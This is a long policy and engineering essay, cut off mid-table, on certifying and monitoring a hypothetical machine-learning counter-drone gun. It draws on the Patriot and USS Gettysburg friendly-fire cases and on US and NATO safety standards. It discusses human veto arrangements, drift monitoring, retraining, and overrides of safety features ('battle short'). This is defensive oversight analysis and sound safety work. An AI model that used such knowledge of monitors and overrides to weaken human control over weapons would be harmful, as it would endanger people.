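US Central Command blamed a faulty IFF transponder on the Tornado. Aviation Week reported that the command's investigators found that the Patriot crew believed it was defending itself and followed the rules then in force. If so, better discipline by that crew would not have saved the aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Without that support, operators with more control would have made more decisions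 using the same icons on their screens.

### The F/A-18 that USS Gettysburg shot down

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking ships with missiles and drones. On 22 December, local time, the cruiser fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

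IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing intermittently for weeks. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having problems too.

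The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two of the returning jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the cruiser then identified them as anti-ship missiles. A military lawyer with the strike group was among the first to notice friendly tracks where the anti-ship missiles were supposed to be. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser fired two missiles within about one minute, so even a fairly prompt order might have come too late for the second jet.

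The investigators blamed the cruiser's captain most heavily. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and considered it wrong given all the information available to the crew. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they also found people throughout the chain of command too reliant on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates keep speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake.

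The cruiser's crew had few chances to learn how the rest of the strike group worked. The ship operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and it took no part in planning that day's attack on Yemen. The air wing's defense briefing went out without full approval and did not reach every unit. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from poor equipment and limited practice.

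The two cases overlap, though the sorting here is approximate, since a weak communication link can be both a design fault and a command problem:

| Kind of cause | Patriot, 2003 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Poor IFF; a largely automatic protocol; software and displays that did not suit the war | Intermittent IFF and Link 16 faults; software defects in the Aegis combat system |
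| Training | The Army taught operators to trust the software | The cruiser had little practice with the strike group |
| Procedure | Existing rules permitted the Tornado engagement; aircraft needed safer return routes | The defense briefing did not reach every unit; watchstanders skipped steps and did not properly report faults |
| Command | Some batteries had weak contact with their headquarters | The captain decided to fire; the fleet commander underestimated the combined risk |
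| Learned component | None mentioned in the public summary | None mentioned in the public findings |

Neither case is therefore evidence that machine learning caused a shootdown. The Patriot report is classified and the Gettysburg report is heavily redacted, so the public record does not completely rule out a learned component, but the published causes explain the shootdowns without one. The cases are relevant to the gun because supervision failed in both. Both crews had to decide quickly using unreliable identification, and an operator checking a learned classifier may have even less idea of when it is likely to be wrong.

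The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis defects. An officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, according to TWZ. Disciplining one captain could not have fixed that problem. The crew would also still have needed to learn to challenge him after the software was repaired, so an inquiry that stopped at the first sufficient explanation would have left one of the two problems in place.

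### Certify the weapon or control its use?

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, thinks that people expect too much of the human at the controls. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued for "meaningful human certification" instead of the more popular "meaningful human control". People under fire are tired, rushed and often wrong, so requiring their approval may do little to protect anyone. She would rather have rigorous testing show, before a weapon enters service, that it performs better than people. This is a demanding standard for a learned component, and Cummings has often criticized machine-learned vision as brittle.

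The Patriot case supports her. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed its procedures, and the operators' approval added little because their information came from the same system. Certification can also expose a fault before anyone is in danger, whereas an operator would have to correct it during an attack.

People who put human control first object to autonomous weapons for two different reasons. The Straits Times reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants them banned. It also reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a dispute with the Pentagon that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better test results could weaken the objection about reliability, but not the objection that it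 is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, however accurate it is.

The best reply to Cummings is that a certificate covers only what the testers thought to test. The gun's classifier passed because every helicopter in its tests had its transponder on, and it was the operators who knew that this is not always so. An enemy can also change tactics the day after certification. A person at the scene can notice that the situation has changed, stop the weapon and answer for the decision. In the Gettysburg case, the investigators thought the information needed to prevent the shootdown was available, which is an argument for repairing the equipment and training the crew so that human control can work.

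Cummings's side has a good answer to the transponder example. An operator who knows the helicopters' habits still has only six seconds to judge a small dark shape on a screen. His knowledge would do far more good if engineers had it while collecting the recordings. If the army wants credit for his judgment during an attack, it should have to measure that judgment, because requiring a human to approve each shot does not show that he can tell a helicopter from a drone.

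Testing the gun and its operators together, with planted errors and realistic time pressure, can settle much of the dispute over the risk of hitting the wrong aircraft. This would certify the human control instead of assuming it works. The result would go out of date faster than a test of the gun alone because crews rotate and skills fade, so each new crew would have to show that it could match the certified performance. Because only six seconds are available, safety has to depend mostly on certification. An approval button does not make the gun acceptable if neither the classifier's test results nor the crew's are good enough.

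### When the machine acts first

American doctrine is moving toward requiring human approval for fewer actions. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which guides how the armed forces choose targets, is unclassified but not public. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, the April 2026 revision includes a new chapter on the future that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current practice. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

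The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. It does not exempt a program from Directive 3000.09, so the chapter is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants to do in the future than of what a unit may do now.

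The gun's veto arrangement already works this way, and the change matters most when the operator is distracted. Suppose he is looking elsewhere for 20% of the classifier's errors and misses 10% of those he does see:

| Arrangement (hypothetical) | Share of errors that lead to a shot | Share of all crewed aircraft, if the classifier errs on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| The gun needs his approval | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | 0.008% |
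| The gun fires unless he stops it | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% | 0.028% |

The classifier and the operator are equally good in both rows, but the gun that fires by default shoots at 3.5 times as many crewed aircraft. Its advantage is that it keeps firing at drones when the operator is distracted, while the other gun lets them through. A base under attack might reasonably choose the gun that fires by default, but its commander should know how much that increases the risk to crewed aircraft.

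More automation could also help if it brought in independent information. Some targeting experts quoted by The Straits Times suggest automatically comparing proposed targets with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. This check suits buildings, which don't move and which planners can examine in advance, but it would not help the gun's operator recognize an ultralight.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Their warning concerned people who still have to approve a decision. Someone who only monitors a machine has to notice an error and stop the machine before it acts, and with the gun they have six seconds to do both.

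## Monitoring the weapon in service and deciding when a change needs new approval

The approval of the hypothetical gun rests on tests of one classifier in the conditions its engineers recorded. After release, the conditions or data the gun meets change over time, away from those it was trained and tested on. Engineers call this *drift*. Drift, a repair or a software update becomes a *material change* when it is large enough to make the earlier safety evidence insufficient. The base then needs new evidence before it keeps using the gun, so somebody has to watch for such changes.

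### What the gun should record

The gun should log every object it tracks, including those at which nobody fires. A log of engagements alone would contain almost nothing that the classifier labeled a bird, so engineers could never find the drones it missed. For each track, they need:

- the raw radar and camera data, so that they can run a later model on the same object
- the three scores, and the exact versions of the classifier and its image processing
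- the light, visibility, sun position and transponder state
- the firing mode, the run-time monitor's decisions, and what the operator did and when
- anything the base later learns about what the object was

Logging 500 tracks a day at 120 megabytes each takes 60 gigabytes a day, or about 22 terabytes a year, which fits on a few ordinary disks. The US Department of Defense suggests in its 2021 guide that an unmanned system keep its last known state and configuration so that it can recover from a serious failure. An investigator would want the same information, so the log should survive a computer crash.

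### Why combat rarely supplies the right answer

To calculate an error rate, analysts need a reliable label for each object, and in combat they often can't get one. If the gun hits something beyond the fence, it may be too dangerous for anyone to go and identify it. If the operator refuses a shot and the object flies away, analysts may not know whether it was a bird or a reconnaissance drone.

Suppose the gun fires on 40 objects in a month and soldiers at the base recover the wreckage of 12, all of them drones. By the zero-failure formula, those 12 recoveries support only the claim that fewer than about 22% of the targets were something else. Even that claim assumes that soldiers are equally likely to find the remains of every kind of target, and they will probably search harder for drone parts than for dead birds.

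The operator's decisions are unreliable training labels, because he makes each one in six seconds while looking at the classifier's answer. Engineers may be tempted to use them anyway, because the gun records every one. If they do, and the operator misses 80% of the classifier's errors, the errors he missed go into the next version's training data as correct answers.

Friendly aircraft are much easier to label. The helicopter squadron knows where its crews flew, and the control tower has records of most other traffic. The next morning, an analyst can match the gun's tracks to those records and count the crewed aircraft that the classifier misidentified as drones, even though nobody fired at them. With 40 crewed aircraft a day, an error rate of 1 in 100 would produce an error every two or three days, and 1 in 1,000 would produce one about every 25 days. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000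 could go unnoticed for years.

This matching would probably have exposed the gun's transponder error within days, because the squadron's records include flights with transponders off. It does not help with enemy drones, or with an ultralight whose pilot told nobody about his flight, because there are no records available to match.

### How many alarms a crew can use

Without labels, the base can still look for inputs that seem unfamiliar. Suppose the gun's out-of-distribution detector flags 90% of objects outside the operating envelope and 2% of the rest. (The second figure is lower than the 5% for ordinary drones because most tracks are birds.) If 1 track in 1,000 is outside the envelope, a day looks like this:

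| Tracks | Number a day | Share flagged | Alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 |
| Inside the envelope | 499.5 | 2% | 9.99 |
| All | 500 | | 10.44 |

Only 0.45 of the 10.44 alarms, about 4%, are real. The crew sees about 22 false alarms for each real one and will soon be inclined to dismiss alarms. Improving the detector so that it catches every unfamiliar object would raise the real share only to about 5%, because such objects are rare. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%.

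The weekly number of alarms is more useful than any single alarm. The gun normally produces about 73 a week. If a new type of drone raises the share of unfamiliar tracks from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the expected number rises to about 101. The base could investigate whenever there are more than 90 alarms in a week. If alarms occur independently, the base would investigate needlessly about once a year and would have an 85% chance of catching this change in its first week. A flock of cranes could also trigger an investigation, but an analyst with the recordings and a morning to review them can identify the cause much better than an operator with six seconds.

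Analysts can also track simpler quantities, such as the share of objects that the classifier labels as birds. A rise from 80% to 90% could mean that the autumn migration has started or that the enemy has found a drone shape the classifier mistakes for a bird. Analysts cannot tell which from the share alone, but they know to check the objects labeled as birds.

Some drift does not show in the inputs. If pilots who used to fly with transponders on begin switching them off, their helicopters still look like helicopters, and a missing reply is not unusual because many other objects send none. The drift detector may raise no alarm while the classifier makes more errors, and only the comparison with flight records would reveal them.

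The base should decide in advance what it will do when it finds drift. The US Department of Defense recommends *flexible autonomy*, the ability to turn autonomous functions on or off in the field without reprogramming. This is partly so that people can quickly turn them off when they lose confidence in them. The base could switch the gun from the veto arrangement back to the advisory one, or use it only to track objects until engineers have looked at the recordings.

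### When the weapon changes and when only its surroundings do

A frozen model can become unsafe without any change to the gun, for instance if a new helicopter type arrives or the base moves the gun to its western edge.

Conventional software has the same problem, and the US Department of Defense uses the first Ariane 5 rocket as an example. On 4 June 1996, the rocket destroyed itself 40 seconds into its flight. It carried software from the earlier Ariane 4 that was needed only to align the navigation system on the launch pad. In flight, this software failed to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space, and the main computer received a diagnostic code instead of real data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and a booster broke away. The Department warns against assuming that a component is safe in a new application because it was safe in an old one. It wants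 programs to assess reused parts, design changes and upgrades for their effect on the whole system.

Retraining a model raises a different problem, because it can change outputs that the engineers didn't mean to change. When a programmer corrects one line of an ordinary program, he can often work out which outputs could change. When engineers add 500 recordings of ultralights and retrain the classifier, any of its parameters may change, and so may the labels it gives to birds and helicopters. But the update has a release date, so engineers can test the new version first. Every gun receives the same file, and the base can go back to the old one.

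The US Department of Defense warns that if one of several identical machines keeps learning after deployment, its behavior may become unique. Crews who move between guns may then find that they behave differently, and evidence from one gun may not apply to another. An army with 200 guns that run one frozen model, each passed by 40 crewed aircraft a day, collects 8,000 cases a day. If the bases are similar, it takes less than four days to collect the 30,000 cases needed to test a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000. If every gun has its own classifier, each gun needs about two years to collect that many cases, and its classifier will have changed again by then.

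### What the 2021 guide allows a weapon to learn

The US Department of Defense considers a machine's validation void if its learned decision rules change afterward. Its eleventh operational precept is that the operator should be able to disable *learning mode*, in which the system changes its own knowledge or decision rules. The thirteenth design precept is that newly learned behavior should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. Engineers therefore have to keep the learning function separate, so that turning it off leaves the validated behavior in place.

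The Department lets a system with learning turned off collect data during a mission, and even work out new decision rules, as long as it only stores them for later study. The gun could run a candidate classifier alongside the approved one without connecting the candidate to the firing circuit. If the two disagree on 1% of tracks, analysts have five recordings a day to examine instead of 500. The Department suggests considering whether to copy a change to all machines of the same type once analysts have validated it.

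The guide is less consistent about learning during a mission. The Department writes in one passage that a system must not be able to act on new behavior until someone has validated it. On the next page, it allows learning mode to stay on if the value to the mission outweighs the risk of using unvalidated decision rules. The design precept may reconcile the two, because it applies only to behavior that influences safety. A gun could reasonably learn in service to predict when its barrel motor needs grease. But its classifier influences the gun's worst hazard, so under the precept the gun should not act on anything new the classifier learns until someone has validated it.

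A learning switch is also a limited safeguard. If the crew turns learning on for an hour and then off, the gun stops changing but keeps whatever it learned in that hour unless it also returns to the approved file. The Department warns that turning learning mode back on may cause unknown changes in behavior. The gun would therefore need a second control that restores the last approved version, and a start-up check that confirms which version is running.

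Using machine learning does not reduce the level of rigor that MIL-STD-882E requires, and each new safety-related behavior has to go through the required tasks again. The Department suggests limiting learned behavior to fixed, verifiable boundaries, which should shorten each round of validation. This works well for a learned aiming function if the barrel can never point at the control tower, but nobody has a comparable boundary for a function that learns to recognize helicopters by their appearance.

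### Keeping up with an enemy who adapts

These rules can delay urgent updates, and people may die as a result. Suppose the gun normally stops 95% of drones, but stops only 30% of those with a new shape the enemy has introduced. If the enemy attacks twice a week with ten of these drones each time, about 84 will get through during a six-week wait for an update, instead of the usual 6. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued more generally, as reported by KJZZ, that for the United States the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

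In this example, though, the base does not need a gun that learns by itself. Engineers could retrain the classifier in two days and test it on the 2,000 recordings of crewed aircraft, if they kept those recordings out of the retraining. If it made no errors, the new version would have a claimed rate of about 1 in 670, well short of the requirement. But if the crew armed the gun only during attacks, for half an hour each time, it would be armed for six hours in six weeks, and about ten crewed aircraft would pass in those hours. The chance that the classifier labels any of them a drone would be about 1.5%. A commander could reasonably accept that for a few weeks while testing continued, provided that helicopters don't fly more often, or with their transponders off, during attacks.

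Learning in service would be more valuable if the enemy changed his drones in the middle of an attack, or if the base had lost contact with the engineers. But it would also let him fly harmless drones shaped like birds over the base for a month, until the gun had learned to ignore them, and then send armed ones. Guns that learn separately have one advantage, since a trick that works on one may not work on the next. An army could get some of that protection by fielding two or three different versions, each tested.

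*Just-in-time certification* is a proposal for preserving both speed and assurance. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) discusses it for factory robots that learn new tasks by watching people. Conventional certification requires the finished system and a forecast of its operating conditions before anyone uses it. An adaptive system isn't finished at that point, so part of the checking would move to the time of use. Engineers write the safety requirements in a formal language and derive a monitor from them. While the robot works, the monitor checks its behavior against the requirements and blocks anything that would break them. The monitor has to check only what the robot is doing now, rather than the huge number of things it might have learned to do. The paper presents this as an addition to conventional certification.

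The method suits requirements that a machine can check from its own measurements, such as a robot arm's speed and its distance from a person. It would suit a gun that learns to improve its aim, because a monitor can compare the barrel's angle with a no-fire sector regardless of how the gun computed that angle. The classifier must meet a different kind of requirement, which is never to label a crewed aircraft as a drone. A monitor can enforce this only if it can identify crewed aircraft itself, in which case the gun would have little need for the classifier.

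The gun could instead test each new version of its classifier automatically before using it. With 30,000 stored recordings of crewed aircraft, it could complete the test in 50 minutes and keep the old version if the new one made a single error. A classifier exactly at the limit of 1 error in 10,000 would have a 5% chance of passing. But if the gun produced a version that bad every night, and the test results were independent, the chance that at least one had passed would exceed 50% after 14 nights. The recordings would also predate the latest change in traffic, and that change may be the reason for retraining. An automatic test is a good way to reject bad versions quickly, but the engineers should still examine the ones that pass.

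Eder and colleagues raise two further difficulties that apply to weapons. A robot that learns a task from a person may perform it with different movements, so a safety assessment of the demonstration may not hold for what the robot learned. And in reinforcement learning, a machine has to try bad actions as well as good ones to learn which are which. A gun can do that in a simulator, but letting it learn by firing at real helicopters would be unacceptable.

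### A better total and a worse gun

Engineers retrain the classifier with recordings of the new drones and run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 test cases. They chose these cases to be harder than ordinary traffic, so the error rates are higher than those the crew would see.

| Test cases | Number | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 150 | 4 (2.7%) | 12 (8.0%) |
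| All other light | 2,850 | 26 (0.9%) | 12 (0.4%) |
| Total | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 24 (0.8%) |

The new version makes a fifth fewer errors in total but three times as many in low sun. A program manager in a hurry might install it on the basis of the total. If more than about 8% of otherwise similar cases were in low sun, it would make more errors overall than the old version. At the western edge of the base, where 40% are in low sun, it would make about twice as many.

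The evidence for the deterioration in low sun is also stronger than the evidence for the overall improvement. Because both versions were tested on the same cases, engineers can compare them using only the disagreements, the cases where one version was right and the other wrong. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either. In low sun there must be at least eight disagreements, all favoring the old version, and a split that one-sided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Across the whole set there must be at least 22, with 14 favoring the new version and 8 the old, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time.

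The figures depend on how many cases changed in each direction. If the new version corrected all four of the old low-sun errors and made 12 new ones, the probability of seeing a low-sun difference at least this large by chance would be about 8% instead of under 1%. The engineers have the list of cases and should report the number that changed in each direction along with the totals.

They should also report what kind of errors these are. If the four old errors were all drones labeled as birds, and five of the 12 new ones are helicopters labeled as drones, the new version has introduced a danger to aircraft that can't be seen from the total.

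The new version might still be worth installing. The gun's release already forbids firing when the sun is below 15 degrees and close to the camera's line of sight, so errors inside that band would not lead to shots if the crew obeys the limit. But engineers set the 15-degree boundary using the old version, and the new one may start to fail at 20 degrees. They would have to find the boundary again from the logged sun positions and tighten the limit if necessary. Alternatively, the gun could use the old version in low sun and the new one otherwise, which would require adding and testing a switch between them.

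A program should write its acceptance rule before it sees any results. For the gun, the rule could be that no version goes into service if it labels more crewed aircraft as drones than its predecessor in any of the listed conditions, even if its total number of such errors falls. A good version may fail this rule by chance in a condition with few test cases, and collecting more cases there makes that less likely. Tests like this, called *regression tests*, check that a change has not damaged something that used to work. They are routine for ordinary software, but for a learned component they need to cover every condition in the operating envelope, because the engineers cannot predict where the damage will be.

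### Which evidence carries over

Starting again after every change would be wasteful, since much of the gun does not depend on the classifier. The evidence to renew depends on what changed:

| Evidence | Same model, new surroundings | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical stops and key switch | Carries over, unless protected places have moved | Carries over |
| Hazard analysis | Review for new aircraft, people and buildings | Carries over if the classifier has the same job and the same control over firing |
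| Run-time monitor | Recheck limits that depend on local traffic | Limits on position and motion carry over; test the whole gun again with the new model |
| Records of data collection | Compare with conditions at the new place | Examine every added recording and label |
| Classifier error rates | Carry over only where conditions match | Repeat all tests, condition by condition |
| Conversion to the gun's computer | Carries over if the hardware is the same | Repeat, since rounding may affect new scores |
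| Operator's rate of catching errors | Measure again if the traffic or the picture has changed | Measure again, since the errors may look different |

If the gun learned in service, the second column would apply after every change it made to itself, which is a good reason for the guide to require validation before use.

The old test recordings show whether a retrained model still gets old cases right. They are weaker evidence of its true error rate if the engineers studied the old errors while correcting them, so the program also needs recordings the engineers have not seen. A slower model can cause problems even if its labels are perfect. If it takes a second longer to reach a score, the operator has five seconds to decide instead of six, and the program's measurements of how often he catches an error no longer apply.

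### The counter-drone memorandum and "material change"

In late September 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum, *Accelerating Employment of Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems to Protect American Airspace Sovereignty*, that would cover a weapon like the gun. According to the department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer republished, the services must not repeat a weapon's safety review for the same configuration and use case unless "a material change creates a new risk". Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk and use relevant earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions. If they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office.

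The rule makes sense for most of the gun. Once one safety board has established that the shells are safe to store and the firing circuit resists stray radio signals, a second board would learn little by checking again at the next base. The rule makes less sense for the classifier if officials treat a new base as the same use case, because the gun at the western edge may make several times as many errors even though its parts and purpose are the same.

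The announcement does not define "material change", and "new risk" is also open to argument. In the retraining example, firing on a crewed aircraft was already on the hazard list, so an official in a hurry could argue that the new version only increases an existing risk. The better reply is that a classifier with different parameters is a different configuration, so the bar on repeat reviews does not apply to it.

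A program can avoid much of this argument by fixing the terms at the first review. The configuration should include the model file, the image-processing software, the sensors and the 0.95 score limit. The use case should include the operating limits as well as the words "base defense against small drones". With those definitions, most decisions are fairly easy:

| Change (hypothetical) | Material? | Why |
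|---|---|---|
| A replacement barrel of the same type | No | No evidence depends on the individual barrel |
| A security patch that leaves the model file alone | Probably not | The stored recordings should give identical scores, at the same speed |
| A newer type of camera | Yes | The test recordings came from the old type |
| A score limit of 0.90 instead of 0.95 | Yes | The parameters are the same, but more crewed aircraft may exceed the limit |
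| A new helicopter type at the base | Yes, until tests cover it | Its error rate is unknown |
| A retrained classifier | Yes | Any label may have changed |
| The veto arrangement in place of the trigger | Yes | The gun fires if the operator does nothing |

A material change does not always require a full review. For the new helicopter type, the board could review only the new recordings and the monitor's limits. The memorandum encourages time-limited approvals, which would suit the commander who wants to use a quickly retrained classifier for six weeks.

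Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it removes references to a deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organization. None of the reported corrections concerns the weapons safety rule. Officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. This could discourage unjustified delays, but it could also discourage a safety board from asking for another month of recordings. A board that asks for more should state which claim the old evidence no longer supports and how many new cases it needs.

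### Who is watching

In a survey the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 14 October 2026, three of ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their AI projects after deployment. KJZZ also reports that six had identified risks in using their projects in operation, and that four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Those tenets, from a 2021 memo, encourage monitoring but are not binding.

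The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the ten in the survey as selected cases, so the survey cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole department. "Don't know" may also mean that an early project has not made its plans yet. It is still a bad sign, because monitoring is hard to add later. If the gun's engineers leave out the data log, the base cannot reconstruct last month's tracks when it begins to suspect drift.

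The office that should help such projects is understaffed. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten responsible AI posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

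*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a newer instruction on military software has, since 8 September, required the Pentagon's components to check performance benchmarks before they deploy an AI capability and to monitor those benchmarks continuously while it operates. The obvious benchmark for the gun is its error rate, but nobody can monitor that continuously without labels. The program would have to name benchmarks that the base can measure, such as the number of alarms per week and errors on matched friendly flights. For AI that developers use to write or test software, the instruction also requires a record of models, versions and data sets. A buyer should ask for the same record for the gun's classifier.

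Monitoring at one base helps other bases only if someone passes on the findings. In May 2026, the House Armed Services Committee's cyber subcommittee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents across the Defense Department. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) explains that the draft covers events in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so, operates outside its approved limits, or declines materially in performance. It also covers weaknesses that could create safety risks. Service members, civilian employees and contractors who report in good faith would get some protection, though for contractors the draft rules out only adverse contract action based solely on the report.

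The words "could foreseeably" would make a large difference for the gun. If an operator catches 90% of the helicopters that the classifier labels as drones, there are nine near misses for every bad shot he approves. Engineers can learn as much about the classifier from a near miss as from a shootdown, without anyone dying. But an operator who refuses a shot may never report it, particularly if he thinks the engineers will take the report as a complaint.

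The House passed its defense bill, including the reporting program, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate had failed to open debate eight days earlier, and that the two chambers would still have to agree on a final text. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying over the bill on 6 October, when it sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to both armed services committees. A weapons program that needs near-miss reports should therefore require them in its own contract and the unit's orders, and give the engineers a deadline for answering them.

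## Checking what compliance with the standards leaves unproved

The makers of the hypothetical gun could comply with every standard, guide and directive that applies to it and still deliver a gun that fires on helicopters. (All figures for the gun are invented.) An auditor therefore has to determine what meeting all of each document's requirements would prove. The munitions rules are a good place to start because they deal well with the hazards they were written for but barely address the gun's main hazard.

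### Why a safe shell can still hit a helicopter

A fuze sets off the explosive in a shell. Its safety-and-arming device prevents this until the shell is clear of the people who fired it. *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a presentation from the fuze conference of NDIA, the American defense industry association, says that most fuzes of the First World War and earlier had a single safety mechanism, and that their warheads were prone to going off accidentally. A requirement introduced with Second World War fuzes was that a fuze sense two independent "environments", physical conditions such as acceleration, before it arms.

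The current US rules are in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017). NDIA conference slides pair them with a NATO agreement, STANAG 4187. The gun's shells could use the acceleration of firing as one environment and the spin from the barrel as the other. A shell that falls off a truck gets a jolt but no spin, so it stays unarmed.

Army fuze reviewers interpret "independent" strictly. Under guidelines presented at NDIA, the failure or subversion of one safety feature must not affect another, and velocity and acceleration do not count as different environments. NDIA slides about Revision F also call for a fault tree analysis, which works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and for tests in which engineers deliberately defeat safety features.

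A question in NDIA's *Fuze Safety Design Quiz* shows how far this strictness goes. A missile's guidance processor sends the fuze a signal that an accelerometer measured 10 g for eight seconds after launch. In the quiz, this does not count as an arming environment. The reason that fits best among those offered is that the fuze did not sense the acceleration directly. A learned component is likely to run on the guidance processor, so the same rule keeps its mistakes from affecting arming.

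The US Department of Defense states this separation explicitly in its 2021 guide. Under the guide, AI should not be able to subvert the safety features for arming, and systems that release hazardous energy "cannot be controlled by AI functionality". Read literally, the quoted words would also forbid the gun's veto arrangement, in which a drone score can lead to a shot. The Department probably does not intend this, since the guide also lets software consent to firing under criteria set by the operator. A program should get the Department's intended meaning in writing.

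These safeguards do not protect a helicopter that the classifier mistakes for a drone. A shell fired at a helicopter undergoes the same acceleration and spin as one fired at a drone, so the fuze arms correctly in both cases. The scope clause of the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous revision, covers only the design of fuzes and safety-and-arming devices. A fuze board could approve the shell without considering the classifier.

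### What NATO adds about munition software

NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016), known as AOP-52, covers the computers that control weapons as well as fuzes. NATO describes it as a reference document and not one for compliance, so a supplier's claim to "comply with AOP-52" proves little. The contract has to state which AOP-52 clauses are binding.

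The method resembles that of MIL-STD-882E, and the gun's classifier would get the same index in each firing arrangement, so the method has the same difficulties with learned components. For example, NATO wants at least two people to be thoroughly familiar with the design, code, testing and operation of each software module. Two engineers could be that familiar with the classifier and still be unable to predict how it would label a distant ultralight.

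NATO also ranks the kinds of evidence in a safety case, from strongest to weakest: analysis that shows the absence of dangerous faults, statistics from realistic operation, demonstrations and reviews, and evidence of good design and process. Engineers can use the strongest kind for an interlock, but they have to begin with statistics for the classifier. They may be tempted to compensate with records of good process, which NATO considers the weakest support.

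AOP-52 is most useful for understanding what happens when people connect systems or use them in new ways. In one of its cases, a coalition company used a GPS device to send the position of an enemy convoy to an attack aircraft. The device briefly lost power. When it came back on, it sent its own position, and a precision-guided weapon struck the company. The device was meant to be a locator beacon for search and rescue, where reporting its own position was the right behavior.

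Data can also change meaning as it passes from one system to another. NATO gives the example of "target elevation", which may be a height above sea level in one system and an angle in another. The gun could misread a drone score in the same way. If a neighboring gun from another manufacturer sent it a track with a score of 0.96, the fire-control computer would accept the number, even though the other classifier might make ten times as many errors at that score. Both guns could still pass their own tests. NATO warns that few well-defined techniques exist for finding such hazards, and recommends walking through a planned operation from system to system.

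NATO's guidance also covers a switch that lets a commander turn off the run-time monitor. Engineers call an override of safety features a *battle short*. The guidance calls for analysis showing that the risk of each permitted override is acceptable, and a design that prevents anyone from activating one by accident or without authority.

### The auditor's table

In the table below, "required" means that the document obliges the programs it binds to address the subject, "advised" means that it only recommends action, and "absent" means that it has no specific provision. The numbers refer to clauses, tasks or precepts. The fuze numbers come from Revision E and may differ in Revision F.

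| Question about the gun | MIL-STD-882E | Fuze rules (MIL-STD-1316, STANAG 4187) | AOP-52 | 2021 unmanned systems guide | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it fire by accident? | Required (4.3) | Required, for arming the shell (4.2) | Advised (4.1.3, 4.1.21) | Advised (DSP-4, OSP-4) | Required in general terms (1.2) |
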